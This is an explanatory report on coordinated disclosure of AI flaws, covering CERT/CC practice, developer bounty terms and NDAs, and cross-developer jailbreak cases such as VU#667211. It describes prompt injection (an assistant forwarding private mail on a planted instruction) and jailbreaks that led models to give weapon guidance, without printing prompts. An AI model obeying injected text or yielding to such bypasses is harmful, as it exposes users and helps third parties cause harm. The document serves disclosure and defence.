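# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for AI flaws found by evaluators in different countries

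## How software flaws are disclosed, and what counts as an AI flaw

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay. Software companies and security researchers have worked this way for decades. More recently, outsiders have begun to find flaws in AI models, such as ways to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Some researchers want to handle reports of these flaws in a similar way. These outsiders work in government institutes, companies or universities, or on their own, often in a different country from the developer. Whether CVD suits AI flaws depends on the purpose of each step.

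### One disclosure, from report to advisory

In April 2025 Binarly, a company that looks for security holes in firmware (the software that starts a computer before the operating system loads), reported a flaw in motherboards made by Gigabyte. *Multiple SMM memory corruption vulnerabilities in SMM module on Gigabyte device* (2025) explains that an attacker who already had administrator rights could use the flaw to run code underneath the operating system, where it could survive a complete reinstallation.

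The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such cases since 1988. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, divides the work into five roles: the finder, the reporter (usually also the finder), the vendor who makes the product, the deployer who has to install the fix, and the coordinator, a third party that helps the others deal with one another. Binarly was the finder and reporter, Gigabyte was the vendor, and the boards' owners were the deployers. For AI models, the developer (the organisation that trains and releases the model) takes the vendor's place.

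Binarly reported the flaws privately to CERT/CC on 15 April because a public warning without a remedy can help attackers more than owners. CERT/CC began notifying vendors on 23 April. A coordinator is useful here because firmware passes from supplier to manufacturer, and a finder who has examined one company's boards cannot easily tell who else ships the same code. Of the 23 vendors listed in CERT/CC's *SMM callout vulnerabilities identified in Gigabyte UEFI firmware modules* (2025), one was affected, five were not, and the status of the other 17 was still unknown when CERT/CC last revised the list.

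Gigabyte confirmed the flaw on 12 June, meaning that it had checked the report and accepted that the problem was real. This step keeps engineers from spending weeks on mistaken or duplicate reports. On 2 July CERT/CC assigned a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number for one vulnerability, so that board owners, authors of scanning tools and Gigabyte's staff could all refer to the same flaw. The flaw also received a severity score of 8.2 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score reflects both how hard an attack is (this one needs administrator rights) and how much the attacker gains (nearly everything), and deployers use it to decide what to fix first.

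The patch and the advisory came next. An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw and what to do about it. It is part of the repair because a patch doesn't protect anyone until it is installed. Binarly published on 9 or 10 July (it gives both dates), a few days within its own 90-day limit, and CERT/CC followed on 11 July, advising users to install Gigabyte's updated firmware.

CERT/CC handled the flaw together with three related ones, but Gigabyte's updates did not reach every board. All nine models on which Binarly confirmed this flaw belong to families that Gigabyte no longer supports and has declined to update, so their owners got a warning but no patch. AMI, which supplied the underlying firmware, told CERT/CC that it had fixed these problems earlier and informed its business customers under non-disclosure agreements. The flaws still resurfaced in Gigabyte's products, and because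 the earlier notices were confidential, outsiders had little chance of noticing.

### Between silence and immediate publication

AMI's earlier handling was what CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* calls private disclosure, in which a vendor tells only its own customers. *Disclosure Choices* also lists non-disclosure, where nobody is told about the flaw; limited disclosure, where the public learns enough to protect itself but not the technical details; and full disclosure, where all the details are published, typically with working attack code and sometimes without notice to the vendor. Secrecy may keep attackers from learning of a flaw, but they can also find it themselves. Full disclosure lets customers put pressure on the vendor and lets other researchers check the claim, but it also helps attackers in the meantime. CERT/CC argues, citing earlier research on disclosure, that neither extreme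 is best for society.

On 2 November 1988 a self-replicating program, the Morris worm, spread through the networks that preceded today's internet. According to Communications of the ACM, a warning sent from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Within two weeks DARPA, the US defence research agency, had founded the first Computer Emergency Response Team. DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organisation could keep all the necessary expertise in house with so many different systems in use, and that reasoning still holds for coordinators.

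Having a coordinator did not settle when flaws should be published. Twelve years later, Lemos (2000), in *CERT to disclose software flaws*, reported that people still disagreed. Marcus Ranum, a security entrepreneur, complained that full disclosure was creating "armies of script kiddies", meaning unskilled attackers who run other people's tools. Elias Levy of the information site SecurityFocus answered that some vendors would not try to fix a problem until someone proved that an attack was possible. That same week, a researcher had given Microsoft 24 hours' notice before going public. CERT/CC decided to publish every flaw within 45 days, without attack code. A deadline like this gives vendors the time they need and gives finders an equally necessary limit on how long a vendor can delay acting on a report. Two international standards now describe the vendor's role. Standard 29147 (ISO/IEC,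 2018) covers receiving reports and publishing remedies, and standard 30111 (ISO/IEC, 2019) covers the investigation and repair in between.

### Models, safeguards and the ways past them

A developer's options for acting on a report depend first on how it has released the model. A closed model runs only on servers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can change or withdraw it. An open-weight model, such as one in Meta's Llama family, has trained parameters that anyone can download, copy and modify.

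Developers of both kinds add safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. They may train the model to refuse certain requests. They may also run a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak is a way for a user to get past these safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only for one subject or one phrasing. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it far more useful to someone with a bad purpose because they don't have to find a new jailbreak for each question.

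Prompt injection sounds similar but is a different problem. A third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions make the model act against its user's interests. For example, an assistant with access to someone's inbox might forward private messages to a stranger because an incoming email contained instructions to do so.

A dangerous capability finding is evidence that a model or tool can seriously help someone cause harm, whether or not a safeguard failed. For example, an evaluator might show that a model can break into well-defended computer networks with little human guidance. This can happen even if the model has no bug and works just as its developer hoped.

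### Who wants the fix

The flaw in Gigabyte motherboards put their owners at risk, so once warned, they had every reason to install an update if one existed. Prompt injection is similar. It can expose the private messages of someone using an email assistant, and that person would want the flaw fixed.

With a jailbreak, the adversary is the user. The harm falls on somebody else, perhaps the target of a fraud that the model helped to write, who may never have used the model and has no way to update it. The user does not want the patch and will avoid it if possible. This problem is central to AI safeguards but minor in software security, where owners of phones and games consoles sometimes break the manufacturer's locks on purpose and then put off the updates that would restore them.

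In CERT/CC's scheme for CVD, vendors and coordinators prepare fixes and advice, but the last step depends on the deployer, who must apply them. The developer of a closed model doesn't need users' cooperation, because it can change the model for everyone at once on its own servers. With an open-weight model, a user who wants to keep using a jailbreak can keep the copy they already downloaded.

The advisory loses much of its purpose too. A notice about a firmware flaw lets readers protect themselves, but ordinary users who read about a jailbreak have nothing to install, and malicious ones may learn how to exploit the model. A company that has built a customer-service product on another firm's model is still a deployer in the old sense and may want to add its own filter. Other developers also have a stake because a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in similar ones, as Longpre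 and Appel observe in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The case for telling these companies is therefore stronger than the case for telling everybody.

### Patching, mitigating and withdrawing

A "fix" can be a patch, a mitigation or a withdrawal. A patch removes the flaw from the product. A mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to reach or less damaging. Workarounds, such as switching off an affected feature, are a common kind of mitigation. Withdrawal takes the product out of use. CERT/CC considers a patch ideal but accepts other remedies when no patch is available.

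AI models can rarely be patched in the strict sense. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that a repair may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and that a model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. A developer that retrains a model can show that the reported prompts no longer work, but will find it much harder to show that close variants also fail. Much of what people call patching a jailbreak is therefore mitigation, such as putting a new classifier in front of an unchanged model.

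A developer can withdraw a closed model, though doing so is expensive. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, but this does not remove the copies that people already have. However, users of closed models often cannot tell which version they are using, and after a repair nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem. A finder who has kept poor records may then be unable to prove that the flaw existed.

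### Who does the testing

An evaluator is anyone who tests a model they did not build. Longpre and Appel sort AI testing by the tester's relationship to the developer. First-party testing happens in house, second-party testers work under contract to the developer, and third-party testers have no contract with it. They report that many third-party researchers never disclose the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when other developers' systems have the same flaw, partly because the researchers lack legal protection and a clear place to send a report.

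Government institutes are hard to place on this scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When such a body tests an unreleased model by agreement with the developer, it depends on the developer for access, although the developer has not hired it. It also answers to a government, which may have its own views on who should be told about a dangerous capability and when. An academic with an ordinary user account has neither this access nor this obligation to a government.

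### Vulnerabilities, flaws and who decides

All these evaluators need to know whether what they have found counts as a vulnerability. The CVE programme, run by the US non-profit MITRE, defines a vulnerability as a problem in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that results from an exploitable weakness and damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Prompt injection that leaks a user's email fits this definition fairly well, but a jailbreak fits poorly because the model may leak nothing and keep running perfectly while it helps with a crime.

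CERT/CC uses a looser definition, under which vulnerabilities are conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. This leaves more room for AI flaws, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* contains an entry from January 2025 for a "security bypass vulnerability" in OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o.

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate term, "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Intent is what the developer says the system is for, with measurable targets where possible, such as a false alarm rate of one in a thousand for a malware detector. Scope covers the system's limits, including known problems that the developer cannot or will not solve within the next year. Both belong in an extended model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its uses.

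The scheme allows for the fact that models routinely make mistakes. One missed email does not show that a spam filter has a flaw, and even thousands may require little more than new training data. But an easily repeated method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. Similarly, a developer learns much less from one bad chatbot answer than from a measured rate of bad answers.

The definition works well for jailbreaks when the developer states in the card that the system will refuse harmful requests. It works less well for dangerous capability findings, because a model that is very good at finding holes in software may be working as described in its card. For disclosure, it is more useful to define a flaw as any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaches a safety or security policy. This is close to CERT/CC's wording and does not depend on how carefully the developer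 filled in a card, though some dangerous capability findings would still not count as flaws.

Any definition of an AI flaw leaves room for dispute, and software vendors dispute reports too. In 2025, researchers at Tel Aviv University identified a weakness shared by many web servers. Several vendors issued patches, but the team behind Node.js, a widely used programming platform, told CERT/CC that it did not consider the weakness a vulnerability. When a software vendor rejects a report, the finder can publish it and let others check. That is harder with a closed AI model, because the developer may be the only party able to verify the claim.

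Cattell and colleagues would therefore give the final decision to a panel of independent adjudicators rather than the developer. The finder first submits sample inputs together with the outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer checks that the samples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour falls within scope and violates the intent. It can reject the report if the behaviour fails either test, argue that the samples are statistically unrepresentative, or ask for more data. The finder can appeal any rejection to the panel, which may ask for the developer's own data and examine it without showing the finder anything too sensitive to share. If the data do not refute the report, the panel recognises the flaw and the developer is expected to start work on it. Similar processes exist for software flaws. MITRE hears disputes over CVE identifiers, and the commercial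 bug-reporting platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne run appeals or mediation. Cattell and colleagues expect most reports to be resolved without the panel, and they planned a trial for the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference with volunteer finders, participating vendors and independent adjudicators.

The panel is the most useful part of the proposal, though it would have no means of compelling a developer that ignores it. The card is weaker because the developer writes it. One of the paper's examples of an acceptable scope statement says that a model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. A clause on "common use" partly limits the developer's control. If enough people use a model for something the card doesn't mention, the panel can recommend that the developer add that use, or decide that a problem outside the card's scope deserves publicity. But the developer still sets the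 initial scope, and developers were already setting similar limits in practice. Microsoft's bounty programme, as Cattell and colleagues described it in 2024, excluded prompt injection unless the attack reached privileged information belonging to other users.

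## What AI developers accept as a report, and on what terms

An outsider who finds a jailbreak has to check whether the developer accepts such reports. Software companies usually invite reports through either a vulnerability disclosure programme, which sets rules for testing but doesn't pay, or a bug bounty, which pays for each valid report. In both cases the company publishes a scope, which lists the flaws it will consider. A finder whose report falls outside the scope can expect no reward and may get no answer.

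### How many companies have a channel

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 AI vendors, including companies that build applications on other firms' models. The researchers took the names from product lists kept by Gartner, a market analysis firm. They then looked for a reporting channel in the standard file where websites list a security contact, on the main bounty platforms and through web searches. They found no channel for 96 companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, and 16% ran a disclosure programme without rewards. The other 21 companies (8%) gave only a contact address or form.

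Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Model providers did better than the rest, with about half mentioning AI flaws and only 8% having no channel. Piao and colleagues recorded which kinds of flaw the companies that mentioned AI accepted or refused. All nine companies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection accepted reports of it, but only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks (27%) accepted them.

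This pattern fits the difference in who each kind of flaw harms. Google, for instance, told researchers that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible. Meta objected that some AI flaws cannot be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI objected that they "cannot be fixed directly".

The 27% figure comes from so few companies that one changing its policy would move it by nine percentage points. A company with no AI rules in its policy may also still fix AI flaws, as the maker of Cursor, a programming tool, did with a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Piao and colleagues also could not examine invitation-only programmes, which matter a good deal for jailbreaks.

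The researchers also compared the policies with public reports of AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving these companies, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. News coverage probably inflates the 41% figure, because journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a quietly repaired data leak. Even so, a finder has far fewer places to report a content problem than a conventional security flaw.

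### Terms at the largest developers

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could lead to abuse but aren't security vulnerabilities. Prompt injection qualifies if an attacker's text can take over a victim's AI agent (a model that carries out tasks, such as in a web browser) at least half the time. Jailbreaks do not qualify, and OpenAI's examples include those that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay for other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. A finder could submit a serious jailbreak on that basis, but with no guarantee that OpenAI would accept it.

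OpenAI made its private programme for biological risks permanent in July. It pays $50,000, double the previous reward, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under the terms of the earlier *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the NDA covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

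Participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) apply, sign an NDA and receive a set of harmful biological questions that a successful jailbreak must get the model to answer. Anthropic gives them free access to a version of its latest model with the live classifiers in place and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It sets the amount using an internal rubric that measures how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to discuss any jailbreak outside the programme, even one that Anthropic has already fixed.

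Finders outside the private programme can report jailbreaks to Anthropic by email. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and problems with the content of answers, but welcomes jailbreak reports at a separate address. The May 2026 rules for Anthropic's public security bounty also exclude jailbreaks and give a different address for them. Anthropic does not offer payment for emailed jailbreak reports in either document.

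The main source on the other large developers is *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. They report that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) all exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. xAI directs reports of model problems to an email address. Google relies on the feedback tools in its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. They received no acknowledgement after using a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content. The other tool was a form for reporting unlawful content, where Google states that submitting the form does not guarantee any action. Both tools are for reporting a particular answer and have no place to explain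 a method that would produce many more like it.

### Biological and cyber jailbreaks at Anthropic

Anthropic applies very different terms to jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. After the US government's reported intervention over the model's cyber capabilities, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for these jailbreaks on the bounty platform HackerOne. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness.

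| Programme | Who can take part | Reward | Right to publish | Right to tell other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | None under the NDA | Findings fall under the NDA |
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Only with Anthropic's consent |
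| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Yes, once the timing is agreed | Yes |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to outside pressure, because the government's intervention gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled cyber reports well. That is plausible, but differences between cybersecurity and biology could also justify different terms. Security researchers have decades of practice in publishing flaws. Defenders can use published flaws to protect their systems, while a published biological jailbreak would mostly help attackers.

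That is a good reason to restrict publication of a biological jailbreak, but a much weaker reason to stop the finder from telling another developer. The other developer could use the report to fix its own model and has a strong incentive to keep the details private. The cyber terms are better on this point, and Anthropic could extend them to biology without making any prompt public.

One drawback of the cyber programme is that it does not pay finders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Finders can rarely choose between the open cyber programme and the confidential one, because the subject of the jailbreak determines where it goes. If they could, those who care mostly about money would prefer the confidential programme and those who want to publish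 would prefer the open one.

### The complaint about confidentiality and silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have three main complaints: many developers offer no way to report jailbreaks, those that offer one insist on sweeping NDAs, and the developers grade the reports themselves. Both find jailbreaks or work with people who do, so they have an interest in better terms for finders. They also have first-hand experience of the reporting channels.

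In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. A finder who hears nothing cannot know whether the danger has passed, so he has no sound basis for deciding when to publish. This single case does not show how xAI treats reports in general, and the company may have acted without telling Barton-Cooper.

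Gleave has personal contacts at several developers, and his experience was better but still uneven. The companies listened to FAR.AI's findings, but they disputed how severe the problems were, decided alone when to update their safeguards, and did not guarantee that they would act on any particular finding. An independent researcher without those contacts may struggle even to get a report to the right team.

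Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and argue that someone outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is too strong if taken literally, because Anthropic invites such reports by email, but an email address without clear terms is a poor substitute for a programme. The gap is wider for non-biological weapons, because the two private bounties concern biology. The chemical weapon jailbreak that Barton-Cooper found in xAI's model would not have qualified for either, even if he had found it in an OpenAI or Anthropic model.

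Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the NDAs mainly because they have no end date. Older software practice limited silence to a few months and let researchers privately warn other affected parties, but the bounty agreements can require silence indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model fails in the same way, and they want an explicit exception for governments as well. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

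Confidentiality terms may deter some finders. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, many commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that participants would have to stay silent even if OpenAI rejected their submissions. Forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled people declined to apply, but the objection is reasonable, because a rejected finder gets no reward and the flaw may go unfixed if the company doesn't consider it serious.

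The third complaint is about grading. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor, and a finder who cannot see the rubric has little basis for disputing the rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. This proposal is more modest than the panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed, because the developer would keep the final decision, but the public could see if it repeatedly overruled the expert.

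Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of a risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. This incentive is real, but they give no evidence that any company has ignored a jailbreak report because of it, and an outsider could not tell such a company from an understaffed one.

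### Why developers restrict reports

Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programmes because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A bug bounty suits flaws that an engineer can confirm and fix. A developer that promised to pay for every prompt that produced an unwanted answer could spend a great deal on near-duplicates without making the model noticeably safer. OpenAI has similarly told researchers that model safety problems are not standalone flaws and usually need a broader approach.

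Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. That seems enough reason to accept reports, even if some jailbreaks take much longer to deal with. The private bounties also show that a developer can keep the work manageable by asking for universal jailbreaks in one dangerous subject and setting a fixed test for success. Google's argument is therefore stronger against a bounty for all jailbreaks than against a monitored inbox for the worst ones.

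Google's other argument, about a user's "own session", makes sense for a jailbreak that produces swearing but not for one that produces instructions for a weapon.

Developers have a better case for secrecy about working prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media gives it to people who want to misuse it before the developer can respond. A prompt can also remain dangerous after the developer fixes the flaw, because it may work on another model, or work again with small changes. A rule that lifts all secrecy as soon as one company declares a jailbreak fixed would therefore be too permissive.

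But the present agreements keep more than the prompt secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers protect full prompts and harmful answers while allowing finders to describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. The public could then learn that a safeguard had failed and how long the repair took, without learning how to repeat the attack. The developers' safety argument does not justify keeping such general facts secret. Developers more likely do so to protect their reputations, though they might reasonably worry that even a broad description would point skilled attackers in the right direction.

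### Preparing to receive reports

In September 2025 two British government bodies, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considered what a good programme would need. Their post, *From bugs to bypasses*, deals with ways round a model's safeguards, or "safeguard bypasses". It distinguishes bounty programmes, which offer rewards, from disclosure programmes. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* explains that the two bodies started from the NCSC's existing guidance on software flaws. They also drew on AISI's work evaluating safeguards and its experience as a judge in a public competition to attack AI agents.

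Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists their main principles. A developer should define the scope clearly enough for participants to know what counts as success. It should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders, so that it doesn't pay people to report what it could have found itself. It should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique number and providing tools for copying and sharing the relevant conversation.

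The private biological bounties define their scope well, because participants have a fixed set of questions to defeat. Google's thumbs-down button tracks reports poorly, at least from the finder's side. Reproduction is harder to judge from outside, because a closed model may change between the finder's test and the developer's check.

The NCSC and AISI also warned that some organisations are not ready. Rowe reports that a developer without mature security management and an established way of handling disclosures might mishandle the bypasses people send it. Sorting and checking reports can take a lot of work, and having a programme does not in itself make a model safer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give some idea of the possible volume. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already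 public. A small company that invited reports without anyone to read them could collect working attacks and fix none of them, and anyone who broke into its inbox could steal them.

Piao and colleagues recommend that the 96 companies without a reporting channel at least publish an email contact, which is surely right for ordinary security flaws. Given this warning, a company that receives reports of severe jailbreaks also needs staff who can assess them, secure storage and some means of changing the safeguards. If it builds on another firm's model, it may have no control over the safeguards, in which case it has to pass the report to the developer or tell the finder where to send it.

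The NCSC and AISI left some of the hardest questions open, including what to offer participants, how public a programme should be and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models. Developers have since answered the first two in different ways, for example in Anthropic's biological and cyber programmes.

### What a safe harbour protects

Testing for jailbreaks usually means asking a model for things its developer's usage rules forbid. A safe harbour is a promise not to pursue researchers who do such testing in good faith and follow stated rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. These figures include any safe harbour clause, and one written for website flaws may not protect someone who tests a model.

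In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy, provided the researcher acted in good faith. The researcher must avoid harming systems or users, exploit a flaw no further than needed to prove it exists, and make no threats or demands for payment. Anthropic alone decides whether someone has met these conditions. It also says it supports researchers' right to publish and to report similar flaws to other companies, but asks them to wait for its written notice before publishing. The policy sets no deadline for that notice.

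All of this applies to technical flaws in websites and applications. The policy excludes testing of the models, so a person who accepts Anthropic's invitation to email a jailbreak cannot be sure that the safe harbour covers the testing that produced it. A lawsuit seems unlikely, but a cautious university lawyer would want clearer wording. Participants in the private biological bounty have clearer legal protection because Anthropic has expressly authorised their testing, but in return they give up the right to publish.

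OpenAI has shown that a company can protect jailbreak research without paying for it. In its 2024 bounty terms on the platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI refused reports of model problems through the platform and sent them to a separate form. But it promised safe harbour for research on those problems if the researcher followed its policy. Such a promise is easy for a developer to add and removes much of finders' doubt about whether they are protected.

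Even a clear promise covers only the company that makes it. Someone who wants to check whether a jailbreak works on five developers' models needs permission from all five. Anthropic's promise also concerns legal action and does not assure researchers that their accounts will stay open, which some may need to continue testing. Because Anthropic excludes residents of any country under US sanctions, even a careful finder may fall outside the safe harbour.

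## Coordinating one finding across several developers

A jailbreak that gets past one developer's safeguards often gets past another's, sometimes with the same wording. Such a jailbreak is called transferable, whereas "universal" describes a jailbreak that works on many subjects. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *FLARE-AI* that AI researchers came to them several times with flaws that affected more than one developer, mainly to ask where to report the flaws. Often the researchers had to fill in a separate form for each company. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a finder who wanted to warn a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in forms.

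The finder cannot count on the first developer to warn the others. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. A company gains little by helping a rival, and the NDAs in some bounty programmes may stop the finder from warning other developers directly.

Attackers can also benefit if developers learn of a jailbreak at different times. If one developer changes its safeguards and lets the finder publish while four others have never heard of the jailbreak, attackers learn what to try on the other four models. A coordinator can prevent this by sending every developer the same report and setting a single publication date. It can also look for affected products that the finder never tested. Security teams are more likely to read an email from a known coordinator than from a stranger.

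CERT/CC already coordinates reports of software flaws across vendors. According to CERT/CC's *Report a Vulnerability*, finders should try to contact the vendor first, and CERT/CC does not accept every report. It gives priority to flaws that affect several vendors and to industries that are new to vulnerability disclosure, so a transferable jailbreak meets both criteria. It also considers stepping in when a vendor has not responded for about two weeks or when the finder wants to stay anonymous.

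### Two jailbreaks and eight services

In spring 2025 CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure of two jailbreaks reported by different finders. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), catalogued as VU#667211, lists eight services affected by the first: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost the same wording worked on every affected service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems. It considered each jailbreak minor on its own but thought an attack was more likely because they affected so many services.

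CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025. The developers had received very different amounts of warning.

| Developer | Date of CERT/CC's notice | Days until publication | Statement on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (for Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |
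| Microsoft (for Copilot) | No entry | No entry | No entry |

Seventeen days is a short time to reproduce a jailbreak, change a safeguard and check that the change hasn't made ordinary answers worse. CERT/CC gives no reason for the late notices. It may have learned only in April that Grok was affected, or it may have struggled to find the right contact. Restarting the disclosure period for each new developer would have been fairer to X, but every late discovery would then have delayed publication for everyone else.

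Microsoft's absence is harder to explain, because CERT/CC names Copilot among the affected services. Copilot used OpenAI's models, so CERT/CC may have expected OpenAI to deal with the problem. But a company that builds on another firm's model can have its own safeguards, and it needs to know when they fail.

DeepSeek's statement shows how a developer can accept the facts of a report and still reject its importance. The example DeepSeek received apparently included text resembling the model's internal parameters and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). DeepSeek replied that the model had made up this text and that nothing had leaked. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

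CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although it listed DeepSeek as affected elsewhere in the same note. The status probably reflects DeepSeek's view that a jailbreak is not a vulnerability. Someone who read only the status would wrongly conclude that the jailbreak had failed on DeepSeek's model.

The note's section on remedies contains a larger mismatch. CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but its vendor table contains only one statement, from DeepSeek, which mentions no specific change. CERT/CC recorded the status of the other six companies as unknown and wrote that it had received no statement from them. Some of them may well have fixed the problem, but a reader cannot tell which.

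### The earlier note about ChatGPT

A case from three months earlier suggests that a developer may respond to a report even when the vendor table has no statement from it. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), or VU#733789, concerns a jailbreak in a single developer's product. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. The vendor table in this note has no statement from OpenAI either, but the note reports that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw and quotes a spokesperson who thanked the finder and said the company was constantly making its models more robust.

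An empty entry in the table doesn't prove that a developer ignored CERT/CC, because companies may answer by email or through a press office without anyone copying the answer into the table. This makes the claim in the April note more believable, but the table a poor record of who responded. The January note names the company that acted, but in the April note CERT/CC attributes the changes to "various" vendors, which doesn't help the finder or a business deciding whether to add a filter.

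CERT/CC also ran its own test of the ChatGPT jailbreak. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed the testers' message for breaking its usage policies and then answered it anyway. Such a test gives the developer independent confirmation and protects the finder from a claim that the report was mistaken. CERT/CC describes no comparable test of the eight services in the April note, and neither note describes a test after the developers had made changes. With a closed model, a coordinator could run that later test from an ordinary account on the day of publication, though the result would hold only for the version then running.

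Both notes have another weakness for anyone who builds on these models. In a machine-readable copy of the January note, CERT/CC describes its notes as limited advisories that mainly identify vendors, not specific products. That copy's product list is empty, so a security team can't use it to check automatically whether the model version in its own product has the flaw.

### What existing reporting systems ask for

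Longpre, Zhu and their collaborators built FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source website released in mid-2026, so that a finder could send one report to everyone affected. They surveyed 12 existing reporting systems to help design it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran four of these, each limited to the company's own products. The other eight accepted reports about any developer's system, and included CERT/CC's form, one from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and several public databases of AI incidents.

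Longpre and colleagues found that only three of the 12 reporting systems allowed anonymous reports. Nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but not for details that developers said they needed to fix a flaw, such as the model's version or whether the finder had reached it through a website or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the flaw was already public, although recipients considered this critical for deciding what to handle first.

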